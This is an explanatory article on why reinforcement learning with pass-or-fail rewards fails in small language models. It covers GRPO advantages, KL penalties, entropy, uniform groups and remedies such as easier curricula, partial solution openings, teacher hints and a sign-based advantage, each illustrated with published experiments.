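# Policy collapse in small language models trained on sparse pass-or-fail rewards, and the role of KL regularisation

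## How a small model is trained on pass-or-fail feedback, and the ways training can fail

Policy collapse refers to several ways that reinforcement learning of a language model can fail. The model may stop changing, drift back to its starting state, settle on a handful of outputs, or lose the ability to earn any reward. Small language models, defined here as those with up to about 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, that determine a model's behaviour), are especially vulnerable to collapse when each answer is graded only as a pass or a fail. This is because they tend to pass less often than large models on the same task, and a model that almost never passes has almost nothing to learn from.

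Discussion of these failures often focuses on KL regularisation, a penalty in the training objective that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. This penalty has prevented collapse in some runs, contributed to it in others, and had no effect in others.

Most such runs use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Tattersall (2026), in *An Improved Post-Training Framework for Small Language Models*, traces GRPO's dominance to early 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model trained with it.

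### The training loop

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and samples the next token from those probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities assigned to its tokens, so for any prompt the model defines a probability distribution over possible answers. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called the policy, and training changes it.

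Each training step starts with a batch of prompts. The policy writes several answers, called rollouts, to each prompt. A program checks each rollout and gives it a reward. The trainer converts these rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each rollout did than a baseline. It then uses the advantages to compute which way to adjust the weights, and adjusts them slightly.

In Tattersall's experiments, a prompt asks for the product of two whole numbers, such as 47 × 92. The policy writes eight rollouts, and a short program checks whether the number between the answer tags in each is 4,324. The reward is +1 for a match and −1 for anything else, including the right number without its tags. This is a binary reward, and it is sparse when passes are rare. Training includes no examples of a correct method, so a good method can become more common only if the policy first produces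 it by chance.

After the update, the changed policy generates the next batch of rollouts, so the training data depend on the model's current behaviour. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about failed training runs, treats this as the most important fact about the loop. A policy that has become worse or more repetitive then trains on worse or more repetitive answers.

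### From a reward to an update

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, gives the general shape of the update, the policy gradient, in one line. For a whole answer it reads:

Δθ ∝ A · ∇θ log πθ(y | x)

Here θ stands for the weights, x for the prompt, y for a sampled answer, πθ(y | x) for the probability of that answer under the policy, and A for its advantage. The gradient, ∇θ log πθ(y | x), is the direction in which changing the weights makes this answer more likely. The weights move in that direction when A is positive and in the opposite direction when A is negative, and the answer has no effect when A is zero.

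Because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, raising the probability of one answer lowers the combined probability of the others. GRPO also applies the same advantage to every token in an answer, so if a calculation starts with a correct step but ends with a mistake, training makes both less likely.

The older algorithm from which GRPO descends, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), gets its baseline from a second network, roughly as large as the policy, that predicts the expected reward. GRPO dispenses with that network and compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt. In the form that DeepSeek prints in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the advantage of answer i is:

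Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose that three of the eight answers to 47 × 92 pass. The rewards are +1 three times and −1 five times, with a mean of −0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.968. Each pass has an advantage of 1.25 / 0.968, or about +1.29, and each failure has −0.75 / 0.968, or about −0.775. The update raises the probability of the three correct answers and lowers the probability of the five wrong ones. Scoring failures as 0 instead of −1 would give the same eight advantages, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancel the change of scale. If only one answer in eight passes, it has more weight in the update, with an advantage of about +2.65 against about −0.38 for each failure.

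If all eight answers fail, every reward equals the mean of −1, so every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, and the code adds a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) The reward then gives no update from this prompt, whether the answers were near misses or nonsense. The same happens if all eight pass. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) calls these uniform groups "degenerate", and most groups can be uniform when passes are rare.

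GRPO keeps a safeguard from PPO called clipping, which limits how far a single batch can move the policy. For every token, the trainer divides the probability under the current weights by the probability when the policy generated the rollout. This ratio starts at 1. With the common clipping range of 0.2, a token in a passing answer stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and a token in a failing answer stops once its ratio drops below 0.8. Clipping does little against slow drift, which the KL penalty addresses. Each new batch resets the comparison, so a few hundred permitted steps can still carry the policy far from where it began.

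### Distance from the starting model

The penalty compares the policy with a reference policy, which is a frozen copy of the model, usually as it stood before reinforcement learning. The measure of difference is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a sum over all possible answers y:

KL(π ‖ πref) = Σ π(y) · log [π(y) / πref(y)]

A prompt might have only two possible answers, each with a probability of 0.5 under the reference policy. If training changes these probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the KL divergence, using natural logarithms, is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), which is 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37. It would be 0 if the policy had not changed. Swapping the two distributions in the formula gives about 0.51, so the divergence is not symmetric and therefore not a distance in the strict sense.

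GRPO puts the policy first in the divergence. Lambert's *Lecture 10* explains that this order penalises the policy for placing probability where the reference places little. If the policy in the example drops the second answer, the divergence reaches its maximum of ln 2, about 0.69. If a policy becomes certain of an answer to which the reference gives one chance in a million, the divergence is about 13.8. The penalty is therefore small when a policy drops some of its old answers and much larger when it adopts one that the starting model almost never wrote.

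The trainer maximises the clipped reward term minus β times the divergence, where the coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty. Tattersall used β = 0.01, which would make the penalty 0.0037 in the two-answer example. That is small compared with an advantage of 1.29, but on a uniform group the KL term is the only term left in the objective.

Real prompts have too many possible answers to sum over, so the trainer estimates the divergence from the tokens it has sampled. DeepSeek's formula for the estimate is q − ln q − 1, where q = πref / π, and it is never negative. In the example, the estimate is 0.14 for the first answer and 2.39 for the second. Their average, weighted by 0.9 and 0.1, is again 0.37.

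According to Lambert, current practice is to fix β at a small value or, in many recipes for reasoning models, to leave the KL term out. A trainer can still record the divergence when β is 0. Lambert shows a log from training OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, with no penalty. The reward climbed while the KL divergence rose and then fluctuated, which Lambert presents as a healthy pattern. A rising KL curve alone shows only that the model is changing.

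Many small-model runs use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) to save memory. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains only additions to selected weight matrices, each the product of two thin matrices. Tattersall's additions to a 1.5-billion-parameter model held about 148 million numbers, roughly 9.6% of the original's size. The run also needed no separate copy of the reference policy, because switching the additions off restores the starting model.

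### Variety and the chance of success

Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. The formula is H = −Σ p · log p, which a trainer usually applies to the next-token distribution and averages over positions. Two equally likely options have an entropy of 0.69, two options with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.33, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. Rollouts on the same prompt are nearly alike when entropy is very low, and become varied but incoherent when it is very high. KL divergence instead measures how far a policy has moved from its reference, and a policy can move far while remaining just as varied.

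The success probability, p, is the chance that one rollout on a given prompt passes. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k rollouts passes, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.1, for example, pass@5 is about 0.41.

A benchmark average can hide how unevenly a model's successes are spread across problems. In *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) tested Nemotron-Mini, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 500 competition mathematics problems before any GRPO training. Its pass@1 was 11.6% and its pass@5 was 31.4%. If the model had had the same 11.6% chance on every problem, its pass@5 would have been about 46%. The lower figure means that its successes were concentrated on some problems, while it failed others nearly every time. During training, problems that the model nearly always fails usually yield uniform groups, in which every answer fails,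 whatever the model's average accuracy.

### Four failures and their traces in a training log

A typical training log records the mean reward, the standard deviation of rewards within each group, the entropy of the policy and its KL divergence from the reference model. Researchers can tell most cases of collapse apart by looking at these four measurements together.

| Failure | Reward | Spread within groups | Entropy | KL from reference |
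|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stall: the reward gives no gradient and the policy stops changing | Flat, often at zero | Zero or nearly so | Roughly flat | Roughly flat |
| Pull-back: the KL penalty moves the policy towards the reference while the reward gives no gradient | Flat, or slipping towards its starting level | Zero or nearly so | Drifts towards its starting level | Falls |
| Narrowing: probability concentrates on a few outputs | Rising or level | Shrinks | Falls | Usually rises, sometimes in spikes |
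| Breakdown: a policy that had been earning reward degenerates | Drops to or near zero | Vanishes once every answer fails | Often rises sharply | Often jumps |

Verma's first serious run stalled completely. The task was too hard for the model, so every rollout failed and the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps. Training can also stall late, when the policy passes every prompt it can and fails the rest. The average reward may then look respectable, so Verma recommends logging the shares of all-fail and all-pass groups separately.

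Whether uniform groups stall training or let the policy drift back towards the reference depends on β and on whether the policy has already moved. The KL divergence is at its minimum when the policy and reference are identical, so its gradient there is zero. If a run has earned no reward since its first step, the policy is still at the reference and the penalty has no effect. Once the policy has moved, the penalty pulls it back if β is above zero, even when the reward provides no gradient.

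*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) documents such a case in a model of about 30 billion parameters, well above the small range. After a damaging update at step 20, all four rollouts in a group were nearly identical. From step 21 to step 70, the reward part of the loss was exactly zero, while the KL divergence fell from 0.74 to 0.055. The average reward for the run was 0.19, against 0.66 in the previous round of training, although the KL curve alone could be mistaken for a recovery. The case also shows that one failure can lead to another, since the policy was pulled back toward the reference model only after it had broken down.

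Narrowing is harder to judge because entropy also falls in successful training. Ghosh and colleagues trained models of 1.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics, and entropy fell in all three while accuracy improved. The decline becomes a failure when the policy no longer samples answers it needs to improve further. *STARE* (2026) describes the usual course, in which entropy decays quickly, rollouts within a group become alike, and the number of useful training steps reaches a ceiling. In *BODHI* (2026), models trained with reinforcement learning produced outputs with less varied meanings than comparison models given the same number of samples.

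Comparing pass@1 with pass@k can reveal narrowing that is not visible in the reward curve. Ghosh and colleagues also trained their 7-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice science questions, with groups of 16, and tested it on a different science benchmark. Its pass@1 rose from 40.1% to 41.6%, but its pass@5 fell from 68.8% to 63.6%. Some of this drop may be harmless. On four-option questions, five random guesses include the right letter 76% of the time, so a model that guesses less will score lower on pass@5 for that reason alone. When the same study trained the 7-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths problems, again with groups of 16, pass@5 improved as well on most of the mathematics benchmarks.

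Stall and narrowing can both end with zero spread in the rewards within every group. Verma's catalogue of failures separates them by entropy. In narrowing, entropy per token falls from about 0.4 to below 0.05, and the answers in a group become copies of one another. In a stall, the answers may still differ, but they are all wrong or all right. Reading a few groups of rollouts is often enough to tell which has happened.

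*Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives a numerical criterion for breakdown. It counts a run as collapsed at a given step if the reward falls below half its value at that step within the next 50 steps and stays below that level for at least 10 steps in a row. By this rule, the paper's two 4-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, collapsed between step 160 and step 600, depending on the model and the data. In every case entropy rose sharply as the reward fell, whereas entropy falls during narrowing.

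The link between rising entropy and collapse appears to be more than a coincidence. When YSS and colleagues discarded the token updates that they predicted would raise entropy, all four combinations of model and dataset stayed stable throughout training. When they discarded both these updates and those predicted to lower entropy, collapse came sooner than with no filter. For Gemma3-4B on one mathematics set, it came at about step 250 instead of step 500. YSS and colleagues deliberately chose configurations that collapse and made four weight updates on each batch of rollouts, so collapse under other conditions may not begin with a rise in entropy.

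Researchers use the word "collapse" for all four failures. A stall is called "zero-advantage collapse" in *AMDKernelVault* (2026), "zero-variance collapse" in *EP-GRPO* (2026) and "advantage collapse" in Verma's book. Narrowing is usually called "entropy collapse", and YSS and colleagues call breakdown "reward collapse". *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* discusses its pull-back as a collapse mechanism. Two papers on preventing collapse may therefore recommend opposite measures, one to keep entropy up and the other to keep it down.

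### Why the size of the model matters

A small model passes the same check less often than a large one. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), when the probability p that a single rollout passes is small, the chance that a group of G rollouts contains both a pass and a failure is about G times p. With groups of eight, a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts gets a usable group about 8% of the time. A model that succeeds once in a thousand gets one less than 1% of the time, so it needs roughly ten times as many rollouts for each useful update.

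Tattersall ran into this limit when choosing a model. Tattersall wanted to use as small a model as possible, but the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 performed too poorly to start from, so the experiments used the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Before training, that model solved 89% of two-digit by two-digit multiplications, 30% of three-digit ones and none of the 100 four-digit problems in the test set. The same model can therefore receive frequent rewards on one kind of problem and almost none on another.

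The number of parameters is only a rough guide to p. On the 500 competition problems that Ghosh and colleagues used, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model had a pass@1 of 15%. The smallest of their three models, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that its developers had already fine-tuned for reasoning, reached 70.8%.

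## A model that never finds a correct answer: the graph search experiments

Training stalls completely when the success probability on every prompt is effectively zero, because every group is uniform from the first step to the last. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), Prakash and Buvanesh call this the zero-reward barrier. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a puzzle that it never solved, and three published methods for learning from sparse rewards failed to help. Adding easier puzzles to the training data worked.

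### The task and the basic result

The puzzle, which Bachmann and Nagarajan introduced in 2024, is to find a path through a star graph. A star graph has a central node from which several branches of equal length extend without meeting. The prompt lists the edges as pairs of numbers in jumbled order. It then names the centre as the start and the tip of one branch as the destination. A small example has six edges:

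81,252   97,124   285,182   97,285   97,81   124,199

The start is node 97 and the destination is node 252. Node 97 has three neighbours (124, 285 and 81), but only the branch through 81 ends at 252, so the answer is 97, 81, 252. The model can reason step by step before it answers. A program then compares its final answer with the true path.

Prakash and Buvanesh name each version after the number of branches and the number of nodes on each path, counting the centre, so the example is Degree-3-Path-3. Their hard version, Degree-10-Path-10, has ten branches and 90 edges. The first step is the difficult one, because the centre's ten neighbours look alike. A model has to follow branches to their tips, or trace back from the destination, before it can choose. A model that picked a branch at random and copied it out correctly would pass about one time in ten. The untrained model never passed,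 which suggests it could not reliably follow a branch either.

The model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Each run used a batch size of 32, five rollouts per puzzle and a KL coefficient β of 0.001, and stopped after 1,000 updates or 24 hours on four H100 processors, whichever came first. The basic algorithm was Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. In both algorithms, if every rollout in a group gets the same reward, all of their advantages are zero.

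On Degree-10-Path-10, Dr. GRPO received no reward during training and solved none of the test graphs. The KL penalty had no effect in this run because the policy never moved away from the reference model, so a different β would have made no difference. The same algorithm did learn Degree-3-Path-3 and Degree-5-Path-5. The untrained model already passed about 20% of the time on Degree-3-Path-3.

### How long to wait for a first success

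More rollouts or a longer run can help only if p is above zero. With p = 0.0001 and 256 rollouts per update, the pass@k formula puts the chance of at least one pass in an update at

1 − 0.9999^256 ≈ 0.025.

About one update in 40 therefore contains a success. Doubling the number of rollouts per update halves the expected number of updates before a success, but a success still takes 10,000 rollouts on average. If p is one in a million, the wait grows to about 3,900 updates, and if p is effectively zero, more sampling does not help.

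A single lucky success can be enough to start learning. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) reports this for a model trained on one hard mathematics problem. The reward often stayed at zero until one rollout passed, and then the model learned the problem quickly. Learning is harder to start in a run on thousands of different problems, because the next success may be on another problem. If β is above zero, pull-back can also undo part of the gain during the roughly 39 updates between successes.

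The graph runs give a rough upper limit on p. If each update draws five rollouts for each of 32 puzzles, 1,000 updates draw 160,000 rollouts. If none passes, p is below about 0.00002 with 95% confidence.

### Why the three methods failed

VinePPO is a method for better credit assignment, meaning that it tries to identify which parts of an answer mattered. Unlike GRPO, it divides the answer into steps and scores each one separately. The trainer restarts the model several times from the point just before a step and several times from the point just after it. The step's advantage is the difference between the average rewards:

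A(step) = V(after) − V(before)

If one of three continuations started before a step passes, and two of three started after it pass, the step's advantage is +1/3. On Degree-10-Path-10, no continuation passed from any point, so every advantage was zero. Each update took about five times as long as with Dr. GRPO, so Prakash and Buvanesh trained for about five times as long. They also increased the number of continuations, but the model still solved no problems.

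Progress Rewards is meant to supply dense rewards, or feedback on the intermediate steps as well as on the final answer. It computes the same difference, but a second model, called the prover, writes the continuations. A step can earn credit when the prover can finish the puzzle from that step, even if the policy cannot. The standard prover is the starting model with four attempts at each continuation, and in these experiments it failed every time as well.

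Prakash and Buvanesh then trained two better provers. The first, trained only on Degree-5-Path-5, solved about 65% of the hard graphs. The second, trained on a mixture of Degree-5-Path-5 and Degree-10-Path-10, solved about 85%. With these provers, 50% to 60% of the steps had non-zero advantages, so the model now had a training signal. It still solved none of the hard graphs, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers behaved too differently from the model being trained. A step from which a skilled prover can finish may not help a model that cannot continue from it.

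Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning is meant to encourage diversity by rewarding the model for getting at least one of N answers right, instead of for its average success. Prakash and Buvanesh used N = 8. The method does not subtract a group average, so a batch in which every answer fails still produces an update, which pushes the model away from those answers.

Training broke down rather than stalling, even on Degree-5-Path-5, which Dr. GRPO can learn. With β at 0.001, answers quickly grew longer and turned into one repeated character. When β started at 0.1 and decreased to 0.001, training stayed stable but success remained at zero. The stronger KL penalty prevented the breakdown but gave the model no information about what a correct answer looked like.

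Prakash and Buvanesh attribute the breakdown to very large weights on failed answers when the failure probability, P, is close to 1. Their formula for that weight is

g⁻(P) = N(1 − P^(N−1)) / (1 − P^N).

With N = 8, however, the weight on failed answers is 8 when P is 0 and falls only to 7 as P approaches 1. It was capped at 3 in training. Failed answers therefore have a large weight at every success rate. A more likely difference is that a weak model has few or no passing answers to learn from. On Degree-3-Path-3, where the model started with some successes, it did learn the task with Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning.

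These experiments do not rule out dense rewards in general. VinePPO and Progress Rewards both score a step by whether a model can reach a correct answer from it. Prakash and Buvanesh did not test partial credit for the text of a failed answer, such as a point for each correct edge, which would not depend on reaching a correct answer.

The results may also depend on the implementations. VinePPO ran on its authors' code, but Prakash and Buvanesh wrote their own versions of Progress Rewards and Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning because no official code was available. Their version of Progress Rewards also estimated step values from rollouts, where the original used a trained network. All the methods learned Degree-3-Path-3, so a serious programming error is unlikely, but the original implementations might still have succeeded on the harder graphs where these versions failed.

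### Which easier puzzles helped

The successful runs used unchanged Dr. GRPO and changed only the training data. Each mixture contained its component puzzles in equal proportions.

| Added to Degree-10-Path-10 | Reward during training | Result on new Degree-10-Path-10 graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Stays at 0 | Solves none |
| Degree-5-Path-5 | Rises | Learns the task, reaching about 85% |
| Degree-2-Path-5 | Levels off near 0.5 | Does not learn the task |
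| Degree-5-Path-2 | Levels off near 0.5 | Does not learn the task |
| All three easier versions | Reaches 1.0 | Learns the task |

A reward of 0.5 means the model passed the easy half of the data and failed the hard half. Its written reasoning showed why the easy half had not helped. After training with Degree-2-Path-5, the model often checked two branches and then answered, which is enough for a graph with two branches but not for one with ten. In Degree-5-Path-2, the destination is next to the start, so the model could look up a single edge instead of searching. On both puzzles, the model could earn plenty of reward with methods that did not work on the hard graphs.

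Degree-5-Path-5 requires the model to follow several branches and return to the centre after a wrong one. The 65% prover had never trained on a ten-branch graph, so its result shows how well this skill transfers. Once a model solves some of the hard graphs, ordinary training can improve it further. Prakash and Buvanesh suggest that the easier puzzles let the model search among whole skills, such as following a branch to its end, instead of among individual tokens.

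They advise including every available difficulty, because it is hard to know in advance which one will help. However, the all-in mixture contained Degree-5-Path-5, which had already worked without the other two. Adding the unhelpful puzzles did no harm in this run, but the result doesn't show that variety can replace a suitable intermediate level. The starting model also has to solve the easier puzzles at least sometimes.

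### Easier problems outside the star graph

Prakash and Buvanesh tested one model on one synthetic task, and they leave open whether the result holds for mathematics or programming. Related experiments suggest that this depends on whether the same method solves both the easy and the hard problems.

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, found a large benefit from easier training problems on systems of arithmetic equations. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct only on problems of complexity 15, the hardest level, it scored 52.9% on new problems of that level. It scored 96.2% after training on an even mixture of levels 1 to 15, and 91.6% after training on only levels 1 to 10. Training on only very simple problems did not transfer, much as with the unhelpful graph mixtures.

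The same work proves a related result for a simplified one-layer network. The network receives two separate chains of n nodes and must output the end of the chain containing a given starting node. If a fixed share of the examples start near the end, the network learns to walk along the chain in time that grows roughly as n². If every example starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end, the network stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with n.

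In this second case, training stalls even though the untrained network often earns a reward. There are only two possible answers, so it passes about half the time on long chains. But it has almost always jumped between the chains on the way, so a pass is almost no evidence that its steps were good.

The spacing of difficulty levels also matters. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) reports experiments on multiplication in which a smooth range of difficulties produced steady progress from easy to hard problems. When the difficulties were widely spaced, the harder problems went unsolved for long periods, after which performance either improved suddenly or remained flat.

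The main counter-evidence comes from Qu and colleagues, who trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 mathematics problems that it almost never solved. Adding 256 problems that it solved about 30% of the time sped up early progress on the hard ones, but progress soon levelled off below what the model reached by training on the hard problems alone. Adding still easier problems, which it solved about 60% of the time, worked even worse. Qu and colleagues attribute this to "ray interference", the tendency of training to keep improving on problems that already yield reward at the expense of problems that do not.

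Training on the hard mathematics problems alone eventually earned some reward on about 6% of them, so adding easy problems could slow down progress that was already possible. Training on the hard graphs alone produced no progress for easy graphs to slow down. Graphs of different sizes can also be solved by the same method, while two competition problems may have little in common. When Qu and colleagues trained on one easy and one hard problem, an unrelated easy problem hindered learning on the hard one. A closely related easy problem hindered it less, but training on the hard problem alone was still faster.

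Qu and colleagues also tried to increase exploration directly. An entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability more widely, made entropy rise out of control even with a KL penalty. Looser clipping raised entropy too, but did not make noticeably more problems solvable. Training on pass@k did worse than ordinary training, which is consistent with the failure of Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning on the graphs.

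### Starting partway through a solution

Another way to raise p is to keep the hard problem but give the model the beginning of a correct solution. The model continues from there, and the checker grades the final answer. Training updates the model only on the tokens it wrote itself. Qu and colleagues used short, fixed openings, which raised the share of hard problems the model could solve by about 13 percentage points compared with the runs that mixed in easier problems.

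Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, adjusts the length of the solution opening supplied during training to keep the success rate, p, near 50%. The variance of a pass-or-fail reward, p(1 − p), is greatest there, at 0.25, compared with about 0.01 when p = 0.01. Every ten updates, the trainer measures the success rate and changes the share of the solution it supplies. For example, if cutting the share from 60% to 55% lowers the success rate from 60% to 55%, the trainer extrapolates linearly and tries a share of 50% next. Harder problems get somewhat longer openings than easier ones. The openings shrink to nothing in roughly the last fifth of training, and all tests use complete problems with no help.

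Beliaev compared this method with ordinary GRPO on about 6,800 difficult mathematics problems, with the same training compute for both. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 similar problems not used in training.

| Model | Ordinary GRPO | Adaptive openings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 19.6% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.1% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.9% | 64.1% |

The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained the most. It reached only 36.2% with openings of fixed length, so most of the gain came from adjusting the length. Its pass@16 also rose, from 35.1% with ordinary GRPO to 56.3%, which is evidence against narrowing.

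After training, the 1.7-billion-parameter model could solve about 17% of the problems on which it had originally failed all 16 attempts. Those failures do not prove that p was zero, because a model with a 4% chance of solving a problem will fail 16 times in a row about half the time. The model may therefore have had a better initial chance on these problems than on the hard graphs.

Plain pass-or-fail training needs only a way to check the final answer. Beliaev's method also needs a complete correct solution to every training problem and some initial sampling to estimate difficulty. The compute comparison does not include this sampling. Beliaev tested the method only on mathematics and has not released the training code.

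### Putting a teacher's work in the prompt

In *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization*, Lee, Lu and colleagues (2026) use a 27-billion-parameter teacher model to help train student models of 0.8 to 9 billion parameters on questions about images. When a student passes fewer than half of its eight rollouts on a question, the trainer can add two new versions of the prompt. One contains a correct answer from the teacher and a wrong answer from the student, in random order and without labels. The other contains the student's wrong answers, marked as wrong.

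The student then writes eight answers to each new prompt, and the checker grades them as usual. Training updates the student only on its own answers, so the student never directly imitates the teacher. The original question also stays in the batch, and the trainer stores hard questions to try again later. A question leaves this store once at least half of the student's unaided answers to it pass, or when newer questions replace it. All runs used β = 0, so the KL penalty did not contribute to the gains.

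The 2-billion-parameter student reached this standard on 28% of the revisited questions where all its initial rollouts had failed. GRPO with the same store of hard questions reached it on 4%. These are training questions, but the student also scored higher on separate benchmarks. It averaged 62.0% on image benchmarks, compared with 59.2% for GRPO with the store, and 50.4% on language benchmarks, compared with 47.4%.

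The wrong answer in the prompt mattered. When Lee and colleagues showed the 2-billion-parameter student only the correct answer, it passed 88% of the time from the start, but an AI judge found that it had copied 87% of its answers. It then did worse on the benchmarks than with GRPO and the store alone. When they showed it both answers without labels, its success rate on these prompts rose from 23% to 56% during training, and the copying rate was 14%. Raising p therefore helps only if the model has to reason in order to pass.

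Lee and colleagues also tested a version that supplied the first 40% of a teacher's solution. At 2 billion parameters, it scored 59.5% on image benchmarks and 46.3% on language benchmarks, while the version that used an unlabelled pair of answers scored 60.8% and 49.1%. This comparison does not settle which approach is better, because the supplied portion was a fixed length, and Beliaev found that adjusting the length accounted for most of the gain.

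The teacher replaces the written solutions that Beliaev's method needs, but it adds computing time. The 2-billion-parameter run took 79 hours on 64 H100 processors, compared with 69 hours for GRPO with the store. If the teacher also fails to solve a question, the student has only its own wrong answers to learn from.

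## A model that is rarely right: small groups on grade-school mathematics

A model that occasionally passes avoids the complete stall of the star-graph runs, but most of its rollouts can still fall in uniform groups, which give it nothing to learn from. In one run with a 9-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, 69% of the groups were uniform. Larger groups and a different scoring rule each raised the model's accuracy by at least 45 points. The untrained model did far better on a more lenient test, so much of the gain probably came from shorter or better-formatted answers.

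### How often every answer gets the same result

Suppose that each rollout on a prompt passes with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all G rollouts pass is p^G, and the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^G. A group is therefore uniform with probability

D = p^G + (1 − p)^G.

| Success probability | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
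| 0.05 | 81% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 0.25 | 32% | 10% | 1% | below 0.1% |
| 0.50 | 13% | 0.8% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |

A prompt with p = 0.99 yields as many uniform groups as one with p = 0.01, but nearly all of its uniform groups contain only passing answers.

Larger groups require more rollouts. At p = 0.01, one group of 64 is mixed 47% of the time. The same 64 rollouts, split into groups of eight on eight equally hard prompts, give 0.62 mixed groups on average. When passes are this rare, the total number of rollouts matters more than how the trainer groups them.

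If prompts differ in difficulty, an estimate based on their average success rate will understate the share of uniform groups. With groups of four, 32% are uniform if every prompt has p = 0.25. If half the prompts have p = 0.02 and the other half have p = 0.48, the average is still 0.25, but 92% of groups are uniform in the hard half and 13% in the easier half, or 52% overall. This follows from Jensen's inequality. D is a U-shaped function of p, so its average across prompts is at least its value at their average p.

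The share of groups that carry no signal can be much higher than the average success rate suggests. Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026), in *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, trained the 1-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-1B on 200 Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark, in groups of four. Over the run, 83% of answers failed, and 74% of groups carried no signal because all four answers received the same reward. If every task had had a 17% chance of success throughout training, only 48% of groups would have carried no signal. The reward stayed near zero for about 600 steps.

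In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues report a similar gap for Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K. They logged 800 groups of four answers from a single run. All four answers failed in 54.75% of the groups and all four passed in 14.5%, so 69% of the groups were uniform. The formula gives 32% for the model's starting accuracy of about 25%.

They also estimated p for each prompt at the start of a run with groups of two. The model appeared never to pass 57.5% of prompts and always to pass 22.5%. From these estimates they calculated a uniform share of 90%, compared with 56% if all prompts were equally difficult. The 90% may be too high, because the figures are consistent with estimates from only two rollouts per prompt, and two rollouts agree by chance half the time even when p is 0.5.

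### A fixed score for each answer

Nie and colleagues trace the lost signal to GRPO's use of the group average as a baseline. Their alternative, the Sign advantage, ignores the rest of the group. With r = 1 for a pass and r = 0 for a failure, it is

A = 2r − 1,

so every pass scores +1 and every failure scores −1. When a whole group fails, the Sign rule therefore still pushes the policy away from all the answers in it.

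The 9-billion-parameter model was trained with LoRA for 200 updates under each rule, then tested on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems. Each run was repeated with different random seeds.

| Group size | Advantage | Runs | Mean accuracy | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No training | – | 25.5% | – |
| 4 | Group mean | 7 | 28.4% | 26.5–30.6% |
| 4 | Sign | 7 | 73.8% | 64.6–90.1% |
| 8 | Group mean | 7 | 81.7% | 80.9–82.2% |
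| 8 | Sign | 5 | 85.8% | 82.6–93.6% |

At both group sizes, the worst Sign run beat the best group-mean run. The Sign results also varied far more, with a standard deviation of 8.6 points at G = 4, against 1.2 for the group mean. At G = 8, a single run that scored 93.6% accounts for almost half of the Sign rule's lead. The other four Sign runs average 83.9%, about two points above the group-mean runs' average.

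Doubling the group size from four to eight rescued ordinary GRPO almost entirely, so the group average can work with pass-or-fail rewards. But the runs with groups of eight also accumulated gradients over eight batches instead of four before each update, and limited answers to 192 tokens instead of 256.

A separate test casts doubt on what the model learned. Nie and colleagues sampled many answers to 200 GSM8K problems, allowing 512 tokens for each. The untrained model passed 81.4% of the time, compared with 25.5% in the main test. After training at G = 4, the group-mean model reached 85.3% and the Sign model 93.2%, a gap of 8 points compared with 45 in the main test. Most likely, the model could already solve most of the problems, and training mainly taught it to finish within the length limit or to present its answer in the form the checker accepted. The runs are still evidence about sparse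 rewards, since a correct solution in the wrong form gets no reward, but they are weaker evidence about learning to reason.

The same test showed no sign of narrowing. Pass@100 rose from 97.2% for the untrained model to 99.4% with the Sign rule, although the test used only one trained copy of the model per rule.

### When pushing down wrong answers raises right ones

The Sign rule penalises failures without any example of success, yet on average it makes success more likely. Nie and colleagues prove this for groups in which every answer fails. Averaged over all such groups, the rule contributes an update in the direction

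(1 − p)^(G−1) · ∇p,

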